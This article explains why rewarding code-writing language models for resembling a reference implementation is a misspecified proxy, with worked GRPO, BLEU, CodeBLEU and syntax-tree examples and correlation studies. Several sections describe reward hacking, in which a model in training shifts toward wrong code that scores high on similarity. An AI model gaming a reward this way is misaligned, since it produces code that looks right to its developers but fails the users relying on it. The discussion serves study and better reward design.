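# Rewarding code for resembling a reference implementation: how the reward goes wrong and what can replace it

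## What it means to reward code for resembling a reference

When developers train a language model to write code, a similarity reward gives the model a higher score the more its code resembles a reference implementation, which is a known solution to the same task, usually written by a human programmer. Papers also call it the oracle, golden or ground-truth code. The comparison may use the text of the two programs, the syntax trees that a parser builds from them, or another model's judgment of their meaning. None of these comparisons involves running the code.

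A very small task is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a function should return true when a number x is greater than zero, and the reference implementation is `return x > 0`. A model proposes two candidates:

- Candidate A: `return x < 0`
- Candidate B: `return 0 < x`

Candidate A differs from the reference by one character and gives the wrong answer for every number except zero. Candidate B writes the same comparison the other way round, so it looks less like the reference, but it is always correct. A reward based on text similarity gives A the higher score.

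A programmer wants this function to be functionally correct, meaning that it behaves as required on every permitted input. Candidate B is functionally correct, but A is not. An execution reward, which comes from running the code, usually on tests, would distinguish the two as soon as they were run on a positive number.

### How a score changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on such training runs, divides one training step into six stages. The training program picks some prompts, has the model write several answers to each, scores every answer, compares each score with the others for the same prompt, calculates an update from those comparisons, and applies it to the model's weights. The update makes higher-scoring answers more probable and lower-scoring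 ones less so. The next step repeats this with the updated model. Researchers call the model in training the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over possible outputs for a given prompt.

In this loop, the model writes its own programs and learns from their scores, so the reference affects training only through the score. In supervised fine-tuning, the usual alternative, the model learns to reproduce a worked solution token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

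Much of the work on code uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. For each prompt the trainer samples a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training raises the probability of an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for one with a negative advantage. The advantage depends only on how the answer scores relative to the others in its group.

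In the running example, suppose the model wrote candidate A three times and candidate B once in a group of four, and that A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.7. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so each copy of A gets an advantage of +0.58 and B gets −1.73. B is the only correct program in the group, yet it gets the largest advantage in magnitude, and that advantage is negative, so training makes B less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size, so scores of 0.90 and 0.89 would produce the same advantages. An execution reward would give each copy of A a score of 0 and B a score of 1, so each copy of A would get an advantage of −0.58 and B would get +1.73.

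Two brakes limit how far the model moves. The first is clipping, which caps the effect of any single update. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. (This reference model has nothing to do with the reference implementation.) The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has departed from another, and so goes by the name of KL penalty. In simplified form the trainer maximises

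average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model),

where β sets the strength of the brake. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and sampled 64 answers per question.

The KL penalty is now optional. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an Nvidia project that trains models through a sequence of domains ending in software engineering, removes it. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), a theoretical analysis, points out that clipping still limits how far the policy drifts at each step without the penalty. But *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without the penalty collapsed in controlled experiments when rewards were rare, with error rising during training. Those experiments trained models from scratch, so they are weak evidence about large pretrained ones. The penalty also doesn't measure correctness. It keeps the policy close to the starting model's behavior, so it protects correct code only as far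 as that model already tended to write it.

### A wrong reward and a model that exploits it

A similarity reward is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that developers train a system on in place of what they want. Every practical reward for code is a proxy, including passing tests, since no test suite covers every input. Rewards should therefore be judged by how they diverge from the goal.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a proxy reward r̃ as misspecified if it fails to rank the possible outputs in the same order as the true objective r*. The two lines of code in the running example are enough to show, without any training, that text similarity is misspecified by this definition, since r* ranks B above A and r̃ reverses that order.

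A model hacks its reward when it gains reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal. In the account of Wang and colleagues, this happens when optimisation systematically moves probability towards outputs that raise r̃ while r* gets worse. A model that writes more and more programs like candidate A because they score well is therefore hacking its reward, unlike one that writes A once by mistake. Hacking requires no intention or understanding. A reward can also be misspecified without being hacked, and it may do no harm in a training run as long as the policy never produces the outputs that the reward misranks.

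Under Goodhart's law, as it is commonly worded, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Resemblance to a human solution may well go along with correctness among programs that people wrote in good faith to solve the problem, but that correlation may not hold once a training process searches for resemblance itself.

Whether a similarity reward is misspecified depends on what the developers want. *KASER* (2026) trains a model to predict the code that a particular student would write for an exercise, mistakes included, so that teachers can anticipate errors. If a student wrote `return x < 0`, then candidate A is the right answer and B is wrong. In this case, resemblance is close to the actual goal. Even so, *KASER* adds a second reward for matching the student's errors, because surface similarity alone may miss the student's logic.

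### Why developers use resemblance at all

For most purposes developers want working code, and they know that resemblance does not guarantee it. Their reasons for using it anyway are practical.

Most public code does not come with an environment to run it in. A change to a real project needs that project's libraries, build tools and settings, in the right versions. Developers usually pack these into an image for Docker, a tool that bundles software with everything it depends on. *SWE-World* (2026) describes building and maintaining such images as brittle, because each code repository has its own installation procedure, and training at scale means starting and managing a great many of them. *SWE-Compass* (2025), a benchmark project, generated environments automatically from the configuration files of selected pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers submit to a project for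 review. About 2% of the first builds worked. Thirty expert annotators then read the logs and repaired what they could, and the project ended with about 4,000 runnable images.

Comparing a patch (a set of line changes to existing code) with the one developers accepted requires none of this. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), the best-known use of a similarity reward, cites the cost of execution and the lack of executable environments as reasons for using it. Its pool held about 11 million pull requests after filtering.

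That argument has since weakened. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Qwen team filtered 33.3 million pull requests down to about a million promising ones. A specially trained agent then built working environments for roughly three quarters of those, and some additions brought the collection to 807,693. This is only about 2.4% of the original pool, but most of the loss came from filtering, where the team dropped changes that were very large or arrived without tests. The shortage of environments is therefore no longer a good reason to avoid execution for well-kept projects with test suites, though it remains a fair reason for other projects. Some code also cannot run in any environment. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), gives the example of code completion, where the target is often a fragment of a program.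 It also cites vulnerability repair, where reliable execution signals are often missing. The survey accepts similarity as a reward in such cases but warns against reading it as evidence of correctness.

Training can also be faster when the reward is similarity rather than running tests. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters under five different rewards. Two of the models write text from left to right, as most language models do. For these, training with tests took 2.06 and 1.93 times as long as training with the simplest text checks, while training with similarity took about as long as with those checks. The other two were diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in repeated passes. The choice of reward hardly affected their training time, because generation took up most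 of it.

The reason with the deepest roots in the algorithm is that a pass/fail reward may give a weak model nothing to learn from. If every answer in a GRPO group fails, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no update. The same happens if every answer passes. When each answer succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of such an empty group is

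pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

*AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, works through the case of a 6% success rate and groups of eight answers. The chance that all eight succeed is negligible, and the chance that all eight fail is 0.94⁸, or about 0.61, so about three groups in five teach the model nothing. At a success rate of 1%, the figure is 92%. With 64 answers per prompt, the 6% case falls to about 2% of groups, but this requires eight times as much sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds the approximation that, for a very small success rate p, the chance that a group of G answers is usable is about G × p. Even a tiny increase in the starting model's success rate therefore raises that chance proportionally, but at p = 0 the chance is zero however large the group.

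Real runs do get stuck there. Verma describes one in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task even by luck. Training can still succeed when the reward starts low. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), where a strict program verifier supplied the reward, training raised the model's average reward on held-out tasks from 0.022 to 0.581. That reward included partial credit for programs that built but failed verification, so the rise does not measure correct programs alone.

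A similarity reward almost never gives every program in a group the same score. Eight wrong programs will usually resemble the reference to eight different degrees, so the trainer can compute an update from the first step. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) already justified similarity rewards partly on these grounds. It added two similarity terms to the compiler feedback because that feedback was sparse and arrived only once the program was complete.

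This is a real advantage, but the extra updates help only if they move the model toward working code. Among eight wrong programs, the one closest to the reference may be a single step from working, in which case rewarding it is useful, but it may also be candidate A. Verma recommends graded rewards as a cure for empty groups but warns that they give a model more ways to game the reward. Rewards can also be graded without measuring resemblance. *AMDKernelVault*, for example, gives partial credit to code that compiles, which can be checked without a reference.

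### Metric, filter and reward

Developers put the same similarity score to three different uses, and its faults do not matter equally in all of them.

When a similarity score is used as an evaluation metric, it grades the output of a finished model. A wrong ranking misleads people who read the results but doesn't change the model.

As a filter, the score decides which examples go into a training set. *Nemotron-Cascade* had an existing model write eight repairs for each problem in three of its data sources and compared them with the human patch. Problems where at least four of the eight repairs exceeded a similarity of 0.5 went into the data for supervised fine-tuning. The filter influences the model trained on this data and will let some wrong repairs through, but it puts little pressure on similarity because the model that wrote the repairs was not optimizing for it, and the selection happened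 once, with a low threshold and few candidates.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) varies this kind of pressure and measures its effect in a toy setting, using four-step arithmetic programs and a learned scorer whose only inputs are which tokens and pairs of tokens a program contains, and the program's length. A scorer that executes the programs always has a soundness of 1.00. The learned scorer's soundness was 1.00 with no selection (N = 1), but fell to 0.64 at N = 16, 0.40 at N = 128 and 0.13 at N = 2,048. The numbers do not carry over to similarity rewards, because this scorer did not compare programs with a reference and the experiment was small enough to run on a laptop. The result is still relevant because the scorer stayed the same throughout and only the intensity of selection changed.

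Training on the score applies far more selection than a filter does, and applies it repeatedly. Wei and colleagues ran 1,600 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 819,000 scored attempts. Each step shifted the model towards whatever had scored well, and the shifted model then wrote the next batch.

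## How resemblance is measured, and which errors each measure misses

### Comparing text

The simplest similarity rewards treat two programs as strings of characters. SWE-RL uses a routine of this kind from difflib, a module in Python's standard library. The routine finds the longest run of characters that both strings contain, then searches the text before that run and the text after it in the same way, until it finds no more matches. If M is the number of matched characters and T is the combined length of the two strings, the score is

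2M / T.

In the running example, the reference `return x > 0` and the two candidates have 12 characters each, so T is 24 for each comparison. Candidate A, `return x < 0`, differs from the reference only in the comparison sign, so M is 11 and the score is 22/24, or 0.92. Candidate B, `return 0 < x`, shares the first 7 characters, which are `return` and the space after it. The longest run shared by the remaining parts, `x > 0` and `0 < x`, is a single character. The routine matches the `x`, which is first in one part and last in the other, so there is nothing to pair on either side of it. M is 8, and the score is 16/24, or 0.67.

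Names, spacing and comments all affect this score, though they usually don't change what a program does. A correct program therefore loses points if it names a variable `total` where the reference uses `sum_so_far`. The score also weights every character equally, so a one-character bug lowers it less in a longer program. In a function of 1,000 characters, one wrong character leaves a score of 0.999.

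BLEU, a measure from machine translation, compares tokens instead of characters. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each n it computes a precision pₙ, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so a candidate gains nothing by repeating a good phrase. The score combines these precisions:

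BLEU = BP × exp( (log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N ).

The exponential part is the geometric mean of the precisions. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference and is less than 1 if the candidate is shorter.

N is usually 4, but the lines in the running example are too short for that, so this one uses N = 2. Three of candidate A's four tokens occur in the reference, and so does one of its three pairs (`return x`). Its score is √(3/4 × 1/3), or 0.5. Candidate B has the same tokens as A, but none of its pairs occurs in the reference, so its score is 0.

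BLEU is harder to apply to code because programming languages have strict, verbose syntax, so even unrelated Java programs share many n-grams. *CrystalBLEU* (2022) deletes the most frequent n-grams, typically the top 500, before computing the score. This removes much of the credit for boilerplate, but the score still depends on wording. In an example from *CodeBERTScore* (2023), the reference returns the position of an item in a list. Both BLEU and CrystalBLEU score a function that reports only whether the item is in the list higher than one that correctly finds its position.

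CodeBLEU tries to repair BLEU by adding information about structure. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, define it as a weighted sum of four terms:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted BLEU + γ × AST match + δ × data-flow match.

The weighted BLEU term compares single tokens and gives keywords such as `return` five times the weight of other tokens. The AST match is the share of the reference's subtrees that the candidate also contains. The data-flow match is the same share, calculated for links that record where each variable's value comes from.

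The CodeBLEU paper's worked example is a Java function with a wrong type, an undeclared variable and a missing closing brace. It scores 75.43 on BLEU, 74.91 on keyword-weighted BLEU, 61.90 on syntax-tree match (13 of 21 subtrees) and 66.67 on data-flow match (2 of 3 links). With equal weights, its CodeBLEU score is 69.73 out of 100, even though it does not compile. A correct function that differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable scores 75.71, 76.46, 100 and 100 on the same four measures, which gives a CodeBLEU score of 88.04. The two functions are therefore 18 points apart on CodeBLEU but only 0.28 apart on BLEU.

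CodeBLEU does less well on a function that should compute the mean of an array but returns the wrong variable. The function scores 95.47 on BLEU and 100 on AST match. Only the data-flow term is designed to catch this error, and with equal weights it can lower the score by at most 25 points. Ren and colleagues recommend weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which would raise that limit to 40.

### Comparing syntax trees

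Text comparison is especially unsuitable for Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The main blocks of a Verilog module describe pieces of hardware that all operate at once, so a designer can write the blocks in any order. In *Large Language Model for Verilog Generation with Code-Structure-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) show two modules that do the same thing but differ greatly as sequences of tokens. They trained their model, VeriSeek, with a structural reward that ignores order.

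The reward starts from the abstract syntax trees of the candidate and the reference. A cleaning step discards variable names and the values of constants but keeps the types of operators and statements. The algorithm then compares the two trees from the root down:

1. If the two roots have different types, the score is 0.
2. If they have the same type and neither has children, the score is 1.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm takes each child of one root in turn and compares it, by this same procedure, with every child of the other root that has the same type and no partner yet. It pairs the child with the one that scores highest.
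4. It adds up the scores of the pairs and divides by the number of children of whichever root has more.

The reward is ten times the result. Code that the parser cannot turn into a tree gets −5, and output that isn't code at all gets −10.

Consider a counter that runs from 0 to 9 and starts again:

```
if (count == 9) count <= 0;
else            count <= count + 1;
```

(Here `<=` assigns a value.) In simplified form, the root is an if-statement whose three children are the condition and two assignments. If a model writes `count == 12` instead, the counter runs too far, but the score is still 1.0 because the cleaned trees contain no constants and are therefore identical.

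Now suppose the limit is right but the model writes `count - 1`. The conditions and the assignments that reset the counter match fully. In the remaining pair of assignments, the target matches but the model subtracts where the reference adds, so the pair scores 1/2. The overall score is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.83.

A third model writes a correct counter in a single line with Verilog's conditional operator:

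```
count <= (count == 9) ? 0 : count + 1;
```

The root is now an assignment instead of an if-statement, so the score is 0. In a complete module, matching declarations around this code would bring the three scores closer together, but the correct counter would still score lowest.

The algorithm misses swapped signals as well as wrong constants. A circuit that should output `sel ? a : b` (a if sel is true, otherwise b) scores 1.0 if it outputs `sel ? b : a`, which selects the wrong input every time. When the algorithm does detect an error, the penalty depends on the error's depth in the tree, because the algorithm takes an average at each level. The wrong operator in the counter lowered the score by 1/2 × 1/3, or one sixth. If that if-statement were one of ten items at the same level of a larger design, the same mistake would lower the score by one sixtieth.

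Ignoring order is wrong for most code other than parallel blocks. In the running example, the algorithm would give both A and B a score of 0, since `<` and `>` are different operators. It would give 1.0 to `return 0 > x`, which is wrong for every number except zero, because order is ignored. VeriSeek still outperformed other open models on a hardware-design benchmark after training with this reward, so the reward can be useful in practice despite these gaps.

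Ouyang and colleagues use a looser comparison. They list each tree's depth and how often each node type and parent–child pair occurs in it, then measure the angle between the two lists. This structural score makes up 70% of the similarity reward, and a comparison of token n-grams makes up the rest. Candidates A and B have the same counts, so they get the same structural score, but A gets a higher text score because it shares `return x` with the reference. Tree edit distance, one of the measures described in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026), is the fewest edits needed to change one tree into the other. A is one edit away from the reference and B is three.

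Another common measure is subtree recall, the share of the reference's subtrees that turn up in the candidate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, use it in a reward for repairing security vulnerabilities. With S(c) for the candidate's set of subtrees and S(r) for the reference's, it is

|S(c) ∩ S(r)| / |S(r)|.

If every node starts one subtree, `return x > 0` has four: the whole statement, the comparison, `x` and `0`. Candidates A and B each contain only the last two, so both score 0.5. But consider this candidate:

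```
if x < 0: return True
return x > 0
```

It contains all four subtrees and scores 1.0, although it gives the wrong answer for every negative number. The denominator counts only the reference's subtrees, so extra code doesn't lower the score, whatever that code does.

CodeBLEU's AST match has the same denominator and a further weakness. It ignores the tree's leaves so that names don't affect the score, but its parser, tree-sitter, also represents operators such as `>` as leaves. Candidate A therefore matches the reference completely.

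SeCuRepair averages subtree recall with BLEU, a data-flow score and a control-flow score. Extra code tends to lower BLEU and the control-flow score, but the data-flow score has the same form as subtree recall, so half of the reward does not penalize added code.

### Comparing data flow and meaning

A data-flow graph records which values go into which variables. SeCuRepair's data-flow score is the share of the reference's links that also appear in the candidate. Suppose the reference is

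```
t = a + b
return t * 2
```

so that values flow from `a` and `b` into `t`. A candidate that computes `t = a - b` has the same links and scores 1.0, because the graph does not record what the program does to a value on its way. A candidate that returns `(a + b) * 2` directly is correct but has no variable `t`. All the links through `t` are missing, and the score is 0. Data flow does catch the error that the syntax tree missed in Ren and colleagues' example, where a function returned the wrong variable.

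Control-flow graphs show which statement can run after which. The natural way to compare two of them is to count the edits needed to turn one into the other, but this takes too long to compute during training. Yang and colleagues use an approximation, the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, which repeatedly labels each node with a summary of its neighbours and then compares the labels of the two graphs. With k(g, h) for the overlap between the labels of graphs g and h, the score is

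k(c, r) / √( k(c, c) × k(r, r) ).

If k(c, r) is 8, k(c, c) is 16 and k(r, r) is 9, the score is 8/12, or 0.67. A loop that stops one step too early leaves the graph's shape unchanged, while a correct program that replaces the loop with a library call changes the shape a lot.

In embedding measures, a neural network determines which differences between programs matter. *CodeBERTScore* passes both programs through a model trained on code, which turns each token into a vector that also reflects the tokens around it. It then finds the most similar reference vector for each candidate token and averages these similarities to get precision. Matching each reference token to the candidate in the same way gives recall. Suppose the three tokens that candidate A shares with the reference have similarities of 0.99, and `<` and `>`, which occur in similar contexts, have a similarity of 0.90. The precision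 is then 0.97. This method handles renaming and rewording better than BLEU does, and it ranks the correct function first in the list example above. But a single wrong symbol still changes only one term of the average.

Developers can also ask a language model whether two patches mean the same thing, and use its answer (say, 1 for yes and 0 for no) or its grade as the reward. No formula determines what such a judge ignores, so its mistakes are harder to predict. It may miss a one-character bug in a familiar-looking program, or reject a correct but unusual solution. Yang and colleagues decided against using a judge for vulnerability repair, citing a 2024 finding that leading models often failed to tell a vulnerable function from its patched version. Models have improved a lot since then, but the task is still hard because, as with candidate A, the two versions may differ by a single check.

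### Why no score can decide equivalence in general

No formula can give full marks to every program equivalent to the reference and to no others. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. A property of what programs compute is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, and Rice proved that no algorithm can decide such a property correctly for every program. Computing the same function as the reference is one of these properties.

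No computable score can equal 1 exactly when a candidate is equivalent to `return x > 0`. For any program P, consider a candidate that first runs P, ignores its output, and then returns `x > 0`. This candidate is equivalent to the reference if P eventually stops, and it never returns anything if P runs forever. The score would therefore equal 1 exactly when P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs.

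The theorem doesn't make the errors described above unavoidable. It implies that any given method will fail on some pairs of programs, but a simple automatic prover can still show that `x > 0` and `0 < x` are the same. The theorem also concerns programs with unlimited memory. A digital circuit has a finite number of states, so an algorithm can in principle decide whether two circuits behave identically, and hardware companies routinely use tools that do this. VeriSeek's reward gives full marks to the wrong counter because the cleaned trees leave out the constant, not because of undecidability.

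The theorem limits both tests and proofs, but the resulting errors differ. A failed test shows that a program is wrong if the test is right, but no finite number of passed tests shows that a program with unlimited possible inputs is correct. Tests therefore accept some wrong programs. They can also reject a correct program that exceeds a time limit, since a slow program and one that never stops look alike while they run. A valid proof of equivalence covers every input, but a failed search for one doesn't show that the programs differ, because the proof may be too hard to find or may not exist in the system being used. A reward that requires proofs therefore rejects some correct programs.

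Unless a program matches the reference exactly, its similarity score does not show whether it is right or wrong, however high or low the score is. The usefulness of these scores therefore depends on how often wrong programs score high and correct ones score low, which has to be measured on programs that models actually write.

### How well the scores track correctness

An early study by Ren and colleagues reported correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 between CodeBLEU and programmers' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These correlations compare the average scores of whole systems, with four systems in two of the tasks and three in the third. A reward has to rank individual programs written for the same prompt, and system averages provide very little evidence of whether CodeBLEU can do this.

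In their results for fixing small bugs in Java functions, the weakest system scored 90 on BLEU and 81 on CodeBLEU, even though it produced the exact reference fix 3% of the time and its average rating was 1.4 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5. A small fix leaves most of a function unchanged, so a program that keeps the bug still matches most of the reference.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, compared BLEU with test results. They used Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, to write many solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks with tests, and computed each solution's BLEU score against the reference. In their plots for four randomly chosen problems, the scores of correct and wrong solutions overlap substantially, and wrong solutions often score higher than correct ones. This comparison is closer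 to what happens in GRPO, which also compares different answers to the same problem.

In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022) compared metrics with software developers' grades instead of test results. On Python one-liners, when two models' scores differed by less than 5 points out of 100, none of the six metrics reliably predicted which model people preferred. ChrF, which compares short runs of characters, did better than BLEU and CodeBLEU, even though CodeBLEU was designed for code. They did not assess scores for single programs. Each program averaged about 4.5 grades, and they cite an estimate that a stable human score needs 15.

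According to *David vs. Goliath* (2025), the ratio between the scores of equivalent pairs of programs and those of different pairs was higher for CrystalBLEU than for BLEU or CodeBLEU, so CrystalBLEU is better at telling related code from unrelated code. Scoring programs for a reward is harder, because all the programs in a group attempt the same task and many of the wrong ones are nearly correct.

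Later studies measured how well each program's score correlated with whether it passed tests. In *ICE-Score* (2023), BLEU's average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 0 means no relationship) across four programming languages was 0.23. A language model that graded the code averaged 0.34 without seeing the reference and 0.33 with it. *MATCH* (2025) reports figures between 0.32 and 0.53 for chrF, depending on the language and the type of correlation.

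*On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) examined embedding measures such as CodeBERTScore on the output of ten models. The measures had a correlation of only 0.16 with correctness, but 0.72 with editing effort. The two figures use different coefficients, so only the broad contrast is meaningful. The running example fits this pattern, since candidate A is a single edit away from the reference. Resemblance may therefore be a good measure for a tool whose users will correct the code themselves, but a poor one for a model that has to produce correct code itself.

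These correlations are positive, so among programs that nobody has optimised for resemblance, one with a higher score is somewhat more likely to be correct. The correlation may be weaker for hard problems. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a program that looks like the solution is more likely to be wrong on these problems, which may explain some of their training results.

Most of these studies use short, self-contained functions. Large projects offer many more ways to solve a problem, so working code can look very different from the reference. In *AgenticRepair*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) built a system of language-model agents that repairs vulnerabilities in real C and C++ projects. The system submitted patches for 298 of 300 cases, and none was identical to the developers' patch. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of changed lines that both patches share by the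 number that appear in either. The mean overlap was 0.12 and the median was 0.09.

Overlap was low even though 220 of the 298 patches passed the benchmark's check, which required the patched program to compile and to run normally on the input that had originally triggered the memory error. Of the rest, 53 were malformed and could not be applied, and 25 failed the check. Fu and colleagues do not give the overlap separately for the patches that passed, but it averaged at most about 0.16. The overlaps of all 298 patches add up to about 35, and the maximum comes from dividing that whole total among the 220 patches that passed, as if the others had an overlap of zero.

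A patch can pass that check without being correct. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities chosen to be harder to locate. On average, 83.1% of the patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% of the tasks counted as solved when the patched program also had to survive related crashing inputs, produce the right output on harmless ones and pass the project's own tests. If the same proportion of AgenticRepair's successes held up, about 120 patches would remain, and their average overlap could be at most 0.29. The number of correct patches is probably higher than 120, because *PATCHBENCH* selected harder tasks, but the overlap is low even with this pessimistic estimate.

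Line overlap exaggerates how different patches are, because a line counts as different if a single character in it has changed. Shen and colleagues give the example of an agent's patch that adds the same safety check as the developers' patch, in the same place, but with a different error message and an extra comment. Their variant of CodeBLEU for patches removes comments, treats all literal values alike and keeps added lines separate from deleted ones. On the same 300 cases that Fu and colleagues used, between 22% and 28% of the patches from three other agents scored above 0.75 on this measure, whereas only two of AgenticRepair's 298 patches had a line overlap of 0.70 or more. The choice of measure may not explain the whole gap, because the agents were also different. AgenticRepair's low overlap is therefore weak evidence that its repairs were original, but a reward based on matching lines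 would still have given low scores to most of the patches that passed.

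## Why optimising resemblance can lead away from correct code

Training on similarity changes which programs the policy writes, so the modest correlation between similarity and correctness may not last. Let S(y, y\*) be the similarity of a program y to the reference y\*, and let V(y) be 1 if y is correct and 0 otherwise. A similarity reward trains the policy to increase S, and developers hope that V will increase too.

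Policies rewarded for resembling a reference seldom reach the maximum reward, and programs that score just below it may be wrong. The best argument for the reward is that, if the references are correct, a policy that reached the maximum on every prompt would write only correct code. This holds for SWE-RL's character comparison, where only an exact copy scores 1, but not for looser measures such as VeriSeek's tree comparison. Many other proxies also lack this guarantee. For example, a wrong program can earn the highest execution reward by passing every test in a finite suite.

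### The policy has to guess the reference

During training the policy sees the prompt x but not the reference, and most prompts have many correct solutions. The policy therefore cannot aim at S(y, y\*) itself. The best it can do is to maximise the expected similarity, which averages over the references that might belong to the prompt:

E[S(y, y\*) | x] = Σᵣ P(y\* = r | x) × S(y, r).

Suppose that three correct programs are equally likely to be the reference and that any two of them have a similarity of 0.4. A fourth program, a hybrid of the three, is wrong but has a similarity of 0.7 to each. The expected score is (1 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6 for each correct program and 0.7 for the hybrid, so a policy that maximises expected similarity always writes the wrong program.

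Suppose each correct program has ten lines, three of them unique to it, and no two programs have unique lines in the same positions. Any two correct programs then share four lines, while a program built from the most common version of each line shares seven with each of them. That program resembles the correct ones more than they resemble each other, but its lines may not work together.

Real code can behave in the same way. Suppose a function should return a list of scores with the highest first. Python's `sorted` puts the lowest first, so the programmer has to reverse the order somehow, and there are at least three ways to do it:

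```
return sorted(scores)[::-1]
return sorted(scores, reverse=True)
return sorted(scores, key=lambda x: -x)
```

The line `return sorted(scores)` contains everything that the three correct versions have in common but omits what makes them correct. If each line appears in a function that begins `def ranking(scores):`, and each correct version is equally likely to be the reference, SWE-RL's formula gives the wrong function an expected score of 0.881, slightly more than the 0.876 it gives the highest-scoring correct one.

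Whether the hybrid scores highest depends on how uncertain the reference is. In the constructed example, suppose one correct program is the reference with probability q and the other two split the remaining probability equally. That program's expected score is q + 0.4 × (1 − q), which exceeds the hybrid's 0.7 when q is above one half. Similarity is therefore a safer reward for tasks where the prompt nearly determines the answer, such as correcting one line in a function the model can see, than for open-ended work.

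A training set normally pairs each prompt with a single reference, so with enough passes over the data the model could memorise the references and answer those prompts correctly. But developers want code for new prompts, where the model has only the general patterns it learned in training and must again guess among possible references. An execution reward avoids the problem because it gives 1 to all three correct programs and 0 to the hybrid, whichever solution the original programmer chose.

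### A group with no correct program

If all four programs in a GRPO group are wrong, an execution reward gives the group no update. With a similarity reward, if their similarities are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.187, so the advantages are +1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. Training makes the first program more likely and the last two less likely.

That update makes a similarity reward attractive on hard problems but also dangerous, because the scores don't show which program is closer to working. The program at 0.9 may be one step from working, or it may be another candidate A. The program at 0.4 may even be the better start, if it takes a different, sound approach that fails on one unusual input.

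The closest experimental evidence concerns a different kind of partial credit. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a reward for passing every test with one equal to the share of tests passed. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO, and one of these also with a related algorithm. Each run lasted 768 steps and used a group of 16 programs per problem. Rewarding the share of tests passed gave the denser signal. Among groups whose scores were not all the same, 77.5% contained at least three different scores.

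Partial credit did not produce better models. In the main run it sped up early learning, but at the end of training 40.9% of single attempts passed all tests with it and 40.6% without it. With 16 attempts per problem, partial credit was behind, at 55.6% against 57.6%. For another model, Qwen3-4B, it was also behind on single attempts, at 44.2% against 46.4%. Li and colleagues attribute this to a poor match between the share of tests a program passes and how close it is to being correct. A brute-force program can pass most tests even though its approach can't lead to a full solution, and a nearly correct program can fail most tests because of one mistake. In groups without a fully correct program, the updates from different partial successes tended to cancel out.

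Similarity would probably measure distance from correct code no better than the share of tests passed does, because it is less directly related to the code's behaviour. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues did not train with similarity. Their models could also already solve a fair number of the problems, whereas partial credit matters most to a model that can solve almost none. In principle, adding partial credit is harmless only if it leaves the best policy unchanged, which the theory of reward shaping guarantees for certain forms of partial credit.

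### When a proxy counts as hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a proxy that can go wrong. Let J₁(π) be the average proxy reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

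In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Text similarity meets this definition because switching from a policy that always writes candidate B to one that always writes candidate A raises the similarity score but lowers the true reward.

A similarity score would still be hackable even if it ranked every correct program above every wrong one, because the reward gained by matching the reference's style can outweigh the reward lost to errors. Suppose that correct programs score 1.0 or 0.7, depending on their style, and that the best wrong program scores 0.6. One policy always writes the correct program that scores 0.7. Another writes an exact copy of the reference 80% of the time and the wrong program 20% of the time, for an average of 0.92. The second policy has the higher proxy reward despite being wrong a fifth of the time.

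Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains all policies that choose their outputs at random with some probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders them all exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem also applies to policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, so limiting the set to those does not help. Even though the exact copy is correct, among the policies that come close to copying there are always some that score higher on similarity than others but make more errors, unless similarity and correctness order those policies identically.

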